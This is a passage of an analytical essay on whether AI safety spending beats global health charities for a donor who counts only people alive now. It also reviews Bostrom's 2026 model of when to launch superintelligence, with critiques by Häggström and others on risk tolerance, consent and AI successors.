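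Spending has risen quickly since then. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of the main donors and grant-makers, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, though some money may be counted twice. These totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Governments have contributed less. The UK's AI Security Institute says the Alignment Project, which it set up with foreign and private partners, has £27 million for research on making AI follow human intentions.

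Even the 2026 total is less than 1% of $310 billion. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, so $310 billion would be tens of millions of dollars for each of them. Training many more researchers would take years, and a government that tried to spend the money at once would probably fund a lot of weak projects. For comparison, all investment in AI was about 1% of US GDP and spending on climate change was between 0.6% and 1.2%, according to Lashkari's slides.

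Spending on computing power could grow much faster than spending on hiring, especially if AI systems can do much of the research. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Jones suggests paying for safety work with a tax on AI chips, which would raise money from the companies that create the risk. But Gan points out that it is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and that real safety research can also make them more capable. Part of the computing power a government paid for could therefore speed up the technology it was trying to make safe.

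## A donor's choice between AI safety and malaria nets

Jones values an American life at about $10 million, so a safety programme can pass his test even if it spends millions of dollars for each life it is likely to save. Donors can save lives for far less. GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its guide *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at $5,500 with malaria nets, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $3,500 with vitamin A supplements and $4,500 with cash incentives for childhood vaccination. At roughly $5,000 per life, a donor can save 2,000 people with the $10 million that a US agency would spend to save one American.

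### The forum debate of 2022

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, debated in 2022 whether AI safety could meet this harder test without appealing to later generations. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”*, claimed that two beliefs are enough to justify most of the movement's conclusions: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda worked on AI safety and put the AI figure at 10–20%. He had some sympathy for person-affecting views, didn't really identify as a longtermist, and thought this made almost no difference to what he should do. He wanted introductions to effective altruism to leave out the moral philosophy, because each extra premise gives newcomers another reason to stop listening.

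Two months later Alexander (2022), in *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”*, made a similar case. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of world-transforming AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. He wrote that, for anyone under about 50, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He doubted that longtermism often changes what people should do, and used a contrived example to illustrate the exceptions. Suppose someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people, and suppose that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. The two options are equally good if only people alive now count, but the second is far better if future generations count too. Alexander thought donors almost never face a choice like that. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took the same side in his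 Slow Boring essay *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*.

In July a pseudonymous forum member, a 23-year-old man in Britain, estimated his own risk of dying from AI by combining Cotra's forecast with another researcher's 7.9% estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. He got a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years and a 5.3% chance of dying from everything else, so if he died in that period, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause. A commenter pointed out that this is a poor reason to worry about AI. People who die young have usually died of something that kills young people, and the 41% doesn't measure how likely an early death is. The 3.7% is relevant because it estimates the size of the danger, but a donor also needs to know how much a donation would reduce it. The forum member accepted that AI safety was probably not the top priority on a person-affecting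 view.

The main reply came in August from a forum member who compared the cost of saving a life in several ways. He objected to using the US government's willingness to pay as the standard, because he thought donors should compare AI safety with the best opportunities anywhere in the world. His own estimate for AI safety was very favourable. He started from a risk of 10% and used an old estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would remove 1% of that risk. If the spending lasted 30 years, the total of $3 billion would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save eight million people, at $375 each. But he thought such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and he put the cost of doing as much good through animal welfare at about $450. He concluded that AI safety was roughly competitive on these terms, and that giving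 it strong priority might require some concern for future people.

He also worried that it would be dishonest for people who recruit AI safety researchers to suggest that the future makes no difference if they care about extinction largely because it would end humanity's future. Alexander replied that his longtermism amounted to a feeling that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. That is a much weaker commitment than valuing 100 trillion future people equally, but it goes beyond counting the people who would die.

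### How large a cut in risk the money must buy

Alexander valued a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction at 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through the best health charities. The donor's choice then depends on how far $30 million would reduce the risk. Alexander thought it could probably achieve much more than a one-in-a-million cut. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI, which is their own judgement, it would achieve about a third of that cut.

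With current figures, a billion dollars at $5,000 per life saves 200,000 people, if the charities can use that much money equally well. Since 8.2 billion people are alive, the same sum spent on AI safety has to cut the probability of extinction by 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.0024 percentage points, to save as many in expectation. The break-even cut is 0.0022 points against malaria nets alone and 0.0035 points against vitamin A supplements.

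Greaves and MacAskill's cut of 0.001 percentage points in existential risk is too small, on any of these figures, for AI safety to beat malaria nets if only people now alive count. Each life saved would cost about $12,000, compared with $1 if all 100 trillion possible future people count.

The result depends just as heavily on how effective safety work is. In a later online exchange, Thornley used the more optimistic calculations from his paper with Shulman and put the cost of saving a present life at about $9,000, enough to save about two people through malaria prevention. He concluded that concern for future people is decisive in choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention. Another participant replied that even a new Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, would save present lives for $325 each if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. AI safety would then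 be about 15 times as cost-effective as the malaria charities, without counting future generations.

The $26 billion is the cost of building the first atomic bombs, so it isn't evidence about what AI safety research would achieve. It implies a cut in risk of 0.038 percentage points per billion dollars, 38 times what Greaves and MacAskill suppose. But even if the money would otherwise achieve nothing, AI safety comes out ahead of malaria nets as long as the chance that this higher figure is right is above about 6%. At a 10% chance, the expected cut is 0.0038 points per billion, which saves present lives at about $3,200 each.

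That favours AI safety for anyone who takes the optimistic figure at all seriously, but it is also a reason for caution. People can easily overestimate the chance that a speculative project works very well, and nobody can check their estimates. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the money does harm. By contrast, GiveWell describes the evidence for nets as exceptionally strong, with many good studies and continued monitoring of the charity.

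The higher the probability of catastrophe, the smaller the share of that risk a donation has to remove to match the malaria charities. If the risk is 0.1%, a billion dollars must remove about 2.4% of it. At Nanda's minimum of 1%, the share falls to about 0.24%, and at 10% it is only 0.024%. A high estimate of the risk therefore makes it much easier for AI safety to match the charities, but only if the work would remove about the same share of a large risk as of a small one. Someone who thinks the risk is high because the technical problem is nearly hopeless should expect the work to remove a smaller share.

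### Lewis's estimate, in years of life

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) may have been the first published attempt at this calculation. Lewis knew of no earlier one. The paper counts years of life instead of lives. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everyone died at once, they would lose roughly 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion years in total.

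Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or 1 in 10,000 a year. Lewis also assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would remove about 1% of that year's risk, a figure taken from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biological threats. On these assumptions, the spending would save 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each. Lewis's full model, which allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

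Lewis's average of $9,200 is a cost per year of life, whereas GiveWell's figure is a cost per life. If a malaria charity spends $5,000 to save a child who then lives another 60 years, each year of life costs about $83. Lewis's average is about 110 times as high. It probably overstates the gap, because an average of possible costs gives extra weight to the cases in which the money achieves little. The model also put the expected benefit of $1 billion at 330,000 years of life, or about $3,000 per year. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible should use this lower figure, which is still about 36 times the malaria figure.

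Counting years of life saved, rather than lives, also makes it harder for AI safety to match malaria nets. Malaria mostly kills children under five, whereas a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. If saving a child gains 60 years of life and saving the average person gains 32.5, the reduction in risk that $1 billion must achieve to break even rises from 0.0024 to about 0.0045 percentage points.

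Lewis thought the assumptions about risk were fairly cautious by longtermists' standards. If the risk is ten times as high and the same spending removes the same share of it, each year of life saved costs a tenth as much. But on a view that counts only people alive today, timing matters too, because some of them will die of other causes before a catastrophe arrives and the survivors will have fewer years left to lose. A danger in the next ten years is therefore worth much more effort than one of the same size in 2090. A view that counts everyone who will exist anyway avoids this effect, since it includes the people born in the meantime.

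Other considerations could change the result in either direction. Survivors might enjoy extremely long and happy lives, which would make each death a greater loss. Some philosophers deny that the loss of future life is what makes death bad, and on their view the number of years lost matters less. Lewis concluded that on a person-affecting view, reducing existential risk is a good use of money but probably not the best, and that it compares well with extra health spending in rich countries. This gives people who are unsure which moral view is right more reason to support it than if it were worthless on the person-affecting view.

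### What the next dollar achieves

All these comparisons can go wrong if they mix average and marginal results. The average result is everything a programme has achieved divided by everything it has cost. A donor needs the marginal result, which is what the next dollar will add.

A commenter on the August post, who had written about the subject for 80,000 Hours' newsletter, suggested that reducing existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, and by a second point another $100 billion. If a third point cost $1 trillion, the three together would save 246 million present lives for $1.11 trillion, or about $4,500 each, which looks slightly better than the malaria charities. But the third point alone would cost about $12,000 per life, so a donor who arrives after others have paid for the first two should give to malaria charities, even though the three points together would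 be worth their cost.

The commenter thought that work on existential risk as a whole would probably attract at least tens of billions of dollars over the next few decades, and that later donations might do a tenth or a hundredth as much good as the first billion. Others doubted that AI safety had obvious cheap opportunities to use up, because researchers still disagreed about which approaches would work. Returns could rise at first if early donations pay to train people who make later donations more useful.

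GiveWell's figures are averages too, covering grants from 2022 to 2024. From 2009 to 2024, GiveWell directed more than $1.45 billion to its current top charities, which it estimates will save about 340,000 lives, at roughly $4,300 each. An extra $1 billion might save fewer lives per dollar, since it would be about eight times what the top charities received through GiveWell in the year covered by its *Metrics Report 2025*. GiveWell directed about $427 million that year, of which $303 million (71%) went to other programmes and about $124 million to the top charities. Health programmes would probably run short of their cheapest opportunities as well, which would lower the break-even point for AI safety.

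Most donors give too little to change either programme much. They need to know what a few thousand dollars would achieve today at the best available AI safety project, and they can infer little about that from an estimate for a billion-dollar programme.

### Caring somewhat about future people

A donor can give later generations some weight without counting 100 trillion future people. The table shows how much weight all later generations together would need, relative to everyone alive today, for AI safety to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

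| Cut in risk from the next $1 billion | Cost per present life | Value the future needs, relative to people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.038 points ($26 billion per point) | $320 | None |
| 0.0024 points | $5,000 | None |
| 0.001 points | $12,000 | 1.4 times |
| 0.0001 points | $120,000 | 23 times |
| 0.00001 points | $1.2 million | 240 times |

At 0.001 points, about 12 billion future people are enough to make up the difference, which is roughly the next 120 years of births at 100 million a year. Many people who care about their grandchildren's children could accept this without thinking that the far future outweighs everything else. It is also compatible with much of Thorstad's pessimism. Even if the risk stayed at 20% a century for ever, the expected number of lives at stake would be about 50 billion, and the donor needs only 20 billion, including people alive now.

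A donor can also express this middle position as a low discount rate. If the danger is close, a rate of 2% a year makes all later births count as five billion lives, and AI safety saves a life for about $7,600. At 1% the cost is about $5,500, the same as for malaria nets, and at about 0.85% it falls to $5,000. If the next billion dollars buys only a tenth as much safety, reaching $5,000 takes a rate of about 0.05%, which requires the donor to care about people thousands of years from now.

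The July post said that AI safety would be the top priority for anyone who valued the long-term future at two to ten times as much as the present. The newsletter, discussing existential risk in general, said at least 10 to 100 times, because of falling returns. Both figures are far below the 12,000 times that follows from counting 100 trillion people, so a donor can reject strong longtermism and still prefer AI safety to malaria nets. Both still require the donor to give the long-term future some weight.

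MacAskill gave another reason to be open about the longer view. In his reply to Alexander, he said any agreement between longtermists and people focused on the near term is fragile, and could end as more money goes to reducing existential risk or the evidence changes. If AI progress slowed and the danger seemed further away, people who had joined only because they feared for their own lives might leave. They might also decide they had more to gain from getting advanced AI quickly. He therefore preferred to promote the weaker form of longtermism, which he was more confident in than any particular claim about AI.

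The opposing argument is mainly about persuasion. *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, a 2024 post, points out that most people hardly care about possibilities even twenty years away. Its writer found that sceptics who first said AI wouldn't kill anyone often turned out to think that human-level AI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes, a belief that longtermism would not change.

### How 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving explain their choices

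80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 it decided to put most of its new effort there. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) combines a near-term argument with a long-term goal. 80,000 Hours thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can, could plausibly arrive within a decade, and that there is a chance to influence it before laws and norms are settled. But the stated goal is "doing the most good for others over the long term", and the organisation calls the change a bet that might not pay off. Until January 2026 the page referred to AGI arriving by 2030. 80,000 Hours now thinks 2030 to 2035 is more likely, though it gives neither period a probability above one half.

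80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* cites concern for future generations to explain why the organisation moved from global poverty and factory farming to existential risk, and why a war that kills everyone would be much worse than one that kills 99% of people. The chapter then argues, without relying on future generations, that cutting the chance of a disaster that could kill everyone by 1% is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives. That figure is correct if the chance falls by one percentage point, but not if it falls by 1% of its current level.

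80,000 Hours also argues that AI risk is neglected. If AI risk and global health are equally large problems, returns are logarithmic, and AI risk gets 1% as much money, then extra work on AI risk does about 100 times as much good. Logarithmic returns mean that each doubling of spending brings the same benefit, and a field with a hundredth of the money needs only a hundredth as much to double. The argument also assumes that a doubling solves the same share of each problem. Health charities have trials to show what they achieve, while 80,000 Hours admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure.

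The organisation ranks the use of AI to concentrate power almost as high as loss of control. A count of lives lost doesn't measure the harm of concentrated power, or of the permanent dictatorships that worry Greaves and MacAskill.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours' largest funder, supports both AI safety and global health. *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026), which its deputy director for global catastrophic risks wrote to family and friends in April, explains why he thinks AI could transform the world in the coming years and why its current direction worries him. The foundation published the letter to encourage wider discussion. In July, the foundation announced that it would give $1 billion that year on GiveWell's recommendations.

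A large foundation can fund the best AI safety projects, then switch to malaria nets once the next AI safety project looks worse than nets. When it switches depends on how much weight it gives to future people. It can also divide its money among several moral views without deciding which is right. Alexander thought this was the usual reason for funding anything besides existential risk. A donor with $10,000 has too little money to affect the returns in either field, so if they want to do the most expected good, they should give all of it to whichever they think is better.

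## Whether to delay superintelligence: Bostrom's 2026 paper and its critics

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field. If it could cure most diseases and stop ageing, anyone who died during a delay might lose centuries of life. Bostrom's 2003 argument for accepting very long delays gave this loss little weight because it counted all later generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long to wait if only people now alive count, and his answer is usually less than ten years.

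Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will die within a few decades if nothing changes.

### The 97% result

The first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (just over 30). Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if:

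(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success adds only 20 years, making 60 in total, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It rises to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now.

### How long to wait

People can also launch superintelligence later, once safety research has made success more likely. Bostrom assumes that the risk of failure falls by a constant percentage each year. He also assumes that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting, which corresponds to an average of 40 years of remaining life.

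Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it removes more risk than it adds. The gain is r × risk, where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The loss is the 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. That makes it 2.5% × (1 − risk), less a small correction of 0.07% because the year of waiting is itself a year of life. The two sides balance when:

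risk = (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + r)

The best policy is to wait until the risk falls to this level and then launch. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the level is 19%. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
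| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

For a risk that falls by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the same optimal delay, 14.3 years, whether the risk starts at 80% or 95%, but its own formula gives 31.4 years for 95%.

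Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, people gain little by waiting, and if it is very fast, they don't have to wait long. The longest delays are justified when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

The launch date that is best according to the model can still be extremely dangerous. Suppose the risk is 50% now and falls by 5% a year. The best time to launch is then after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and the average life expectancy of people alive today is 774 years. Waiting about 76 years would reduce the risk to 1%, but most of those people would be dead by then, so their average life expectancy would be only about 240 years. Someone who cares whether humanity survives would probably choose the later date, since it raises the chance of survival from 68% to 99%.

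A commenter on the paper suspected that the launch date would keep moving back, because anyone who reran the model a year later would again find that it was best to wait. This doesn't happen if progress is steady, because the level of risk at which it is best to launch stays the same from year to year while the actual risk falls towards it.

### Discounting and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, for people who care less about what happens to them later. Centuries of extra life then count for much less, while the danger of dying soon counts for almost as much as before. With no safety progress, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

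Next, he supposes that each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now, which makes people keener to launch. Finally, he supposes that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. He raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, so that twice as much life is worth only 1.67 times as much. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table shows how the best delay changes as he adds each complication to the ones before.

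| Model | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

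Bostrom says these changes don't overturn the basic result. That is fair when safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year or more. When it lowers a 50% risk by only 1% a year, the recommended delay ranges from none to 29 years, depending on the discount rate and how good life would be afterwards. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress. The exponent of 0.74 comes from health economics, which deals with ordinary lifespans, so applying it to someone's thousandth year is a guess.

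### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research might go much faster once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the time before AGI is available from any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

In Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives and 25% for the year after that. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on. The first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk present when AGI arrives, and each later year removes much less. This is why he finds a pause of 1.3 years best in so many of the scenarios.

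The next table covers the scenario in which AGI is due in five years and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The last column is for the case where people can bring AGI's arrival forward.

| Risk if launched today | Best launch date if AGI arrives in 5 years | Best launch date if people can speed up its arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 years from now | 0.3 years from now |
| 20% | 5.8 years | 1.3 years |
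| 50% | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 95% | 10 years | 10 years |

Bostrom argues that if the starting risk is 50%, people should build AGI as quickly as possible and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 20% if AGI arrived on schedule and the pause were equally long. He sums up building quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

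He also considers what people should do if they don't know the risk but can run safety tests. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so the tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the scenario above, if all the starting risks he considers are equally likely, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. He notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

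The case for speeding up depends on the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, and Bostrom chose the rates of that progress for illustration. It also depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. He thinks the least risky pause is one the leading developer takes while it is still ahead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years.

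A longer pause would therefore need rivals to stop as well, probably through government action or an international agreement. Bostrom lists many ways such measures could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, computing power might build up and cause a sudden jump in AI ability when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. A tightly enforced global ban might also lead towards totalitarian control. He suggests that the United States and China might avoid some of these problems through a limited agreement to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

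### Why safety research keeps its value

None of this makes safety research less valuable. If success brings 1,400 years of life, each percentage point of risk removed before an immediate launch adds 14 years to the life expectancy of people alive today. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best available policy gives them 700 years on average. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the average rises to about 910 years, and if it cuts the risk by 50% a year, to about 1,230. A government could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning, reject a long moratorium and still spend far more on safety research.

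The prospect of very long lives makes less difference to a donor's choice than one might expect, because it raises the value of malaria nets as well as safety work. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the effect of safety work, $1 billion of it would be worth about 115 million years of life, at roughly $9 per year. Nets cost $83 per year of life if superintelligence is ignored, but a child saved from malaria could also live to benefit from it. If a launch soon has a 50% chance of success, that child gains about 700 years in expectation, at $7 per year, so the nets are still slightly ahead.

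### If people don't live to 1,400

Most of these results depend largely on the long lifespan. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or copy minds onto computers. Critics doubt that it would extend life even this much, or that everyone would get the treatment. If there is a 10% chance that people live 1,400 years and a 90% chance that they gain nothing, the average is 176 years and the limit on risk falls from 97% to 77%, which is still very high.

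The effect on timing is much larger. Suppose a successful launch adds only 20 years of life, as in the second of Bostrom's opening examples, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. By his formula, people should launch when the risk falls to 6.4% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay grows from 8 months to about 11 years. If it starts at 50%, the best delay grows from 9.4 years to about 20. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 74 years. His conclusion that delays should be short therefore holds only if superintelligence extends life by far more than a few decades.

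Ordinary medicine might also extend lives while people wait. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 0.07% a year as soon as AGI arrives, before anyone deploys it. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. A commenter complained that he treats this as a variation on the model and never estimates how likely it is. Others asked why he left out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or research on ageing would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that few people have taken up the first and the second has been slow.

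### Jones on growth and extinction

In a 2024 paper on growth and existential risk, before his work on safety budgets, Charles Jones studied the possibility that AI might make people much richer without making them live much longer. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk.

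A rough calculation with figures from Jones's later paper shows why. He values the life of someone with 40 years left at 180 years of consumption, so each year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. Suppose AI would make everyone 50 times richer, and every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. A year of life would then be worth about 8.4 instead of 4.5, and people should accept a one-off risk of up to 47%.

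Suppose wellbeing levels off faster, so that each time income doubles, a further 1% rise is worth half as much as before. A year of life can then never be worth more than 5.5, however rich people become, and they should refuse any risk above 18%. If the AI also doubled their remaining years, the limit would rise to 59%. People who are already comfortable therefore have little reason to risk their lives for higher incomes, though they may accept large risks to live longer. This means Bostrom's case for speed can't rest on economic growth alone.

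### What the 97% does and does not mean

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it doesn't justify launching now when waiting would make success more likely. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, in the same model it is best to wait until the risk falls below 19%.

It also refers to the probability that AI kills everyone, which may be lower than the probability that people lose control of it. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave many people alive. He adds that, on his assumptions, the tolerable probability of building such a system could be as high as 100%. This conclusion depends on counting only deaths and years of life. One commenter objected that some failures could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model gives such outcomes no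 extra weight.

Another objection starts from a footnote in the paper, which says the risk can also stand for the share of people expected to die. On that reading, a policy that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the rest 1,400 years each is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find that policy monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think it better than the gamble, because the survivors could rebuild.

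Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. It shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, and it ignores how the benefits are shared out and the diminishing value of extra years. He also saw possible reasons to treat a lottery that kills randomly chosen people differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. The critic answered that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. This seems right, since in the example above launching is the best choice under those models at a risk of 20% or more.

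### Children, humanity and consent

Life expectancy leaves out much of what living people want. One objection to the forum version of the paper was that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue matters, but said it belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had postponed and might never write.

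Even a modest wish of this kind would justify a much longer delay. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the earlier case of a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, that means 10% of 774 years. They could then delay the launch by about 22 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk of extinction from 32% to about 16%. They wouldn't have to value trillions of future people equally with themselves. Another participant in the discussion doubted that most people would make the sacrifice, pointing to falling birth rates and governments' neglect of the far future.

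The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, one of the paper's harshest critics, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts wellbeing when he should count preferences. If ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, he says, they would be unlikely to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks it is unacceptably paternalistic to dismiss their answers as confusion about what is good for them when everyone's life is at stake.

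Häggström also points out that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery is weak on this point, because a patient decides for themselves, while a company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would have refused.

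People's interests differ widely too. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with eight years left to live should want to launch once the risk drops to 54%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor favours an earlier launch. He rejects the view that people over about 70 have already had a full life and gain little from living longer. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year for excellent health.

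In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that working out the consequences of different choices doesn't settle who should choose. He expected the decision to come from processes that were neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and thought it useful for people to know which outcomes would serve which interests. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result without asking anyone.

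Häggström suspects that the narrow focus gives Bostrom a way to avoid responsibility. If critics attack the conclusion as reckless, he can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. A forum commenter predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan without the assumptions. Bostrom agreed this was plausible. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, only that it might be one part of a more complex moral view. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, announced the paper by reproducing its abstract. The abstract contains the comparison and the slogan, but it also includes the person-affecting assumption and a warning that badly designed pauses could do harm.

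### Delay for the sake of later generations

If later generations count, the main drawback of delay is that something else may destroy humanity before superintelligence arrives to prevent it. Deaths from old age are no longer the main drawback, because other people replace those who die. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delay reduces total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and increases it if AI risk is comparatively low.

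Ord's estimates imply about a 7% chance per century, or 0.08% a year, of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If this risk replaces the 2.5% yearly death rate as the harm from waiting, and safety work cuts AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch superintelligence is when AI risk has fallen to about 0.7%. Starting from 50%, that takes 40 years, compared with 9.4 years if only living people's lifespans count. Bostrom's 2003 argument would in principle justify a far longer wait, but after 40 years so little AI risk remains that further delay would add more risk than it removed. This assumes that a successful superintelligence would end the other risks. If it didn't, waiting would do even less harm.

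A higher background risk shortens the wait. If the other dangers add up to 20% a century, the best time to launch is after 30 years, when AI risk has fallen to 2%. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk. The same warning applies to Bostrom's result, since people who want to live long enough to benefit would launch when the risk to humanity was still far above 0.7%.

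So although concern for living people can justify a large safety budget, it gives much weaker support to a long delay. To justify waiting decades, someone will usually need to care about later generations, expect superintelligence to extend life by only a few decades, or think that imposing the risk without consent is wrong.

### If AI systems are worthy successors

The longtermist case for delay assumes that the future is empty or worthless if AI replaces humanity. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett disputes this, arguing that AI successors might have experiences and goals that matter morally. If so, human extinction wouldn't remove all value from the future, and longtermists would have less reason to prevent it by delaying AI.

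If a future run by AI successors is worth some fraction of a future run by humans, an AI takeover destroys only the rest of the value. The table shows how that fraction changes the 40-year delay in the example above.

| Value of the AI successors' future, compared with the human one | Launch when risk reaches | Best delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 40 years |
| 50% | 1.5% | 34 years |
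| 90% | 7.3% | 18 years |
| 98.5% or more | 50% or more | None |

The possibility that AI systems could be conscious and lead good lives therefore removes the case for delay only if their future would be almost as valuable, on average, as the one humans would create. Avoiding the loss of even 10% of the value of a very large future is worth years of waiting.

A supporter of Barnett's view can answer that we have no good reason to expect the human future to be better. People have often treated each other and animals badly, and their descendants might use advanced technology to do so on a larger scale. AI systems trained on human writing might inherit many human values. If the two futures are equally good in expectation, a longtermist has no reason to delay superintelligence.

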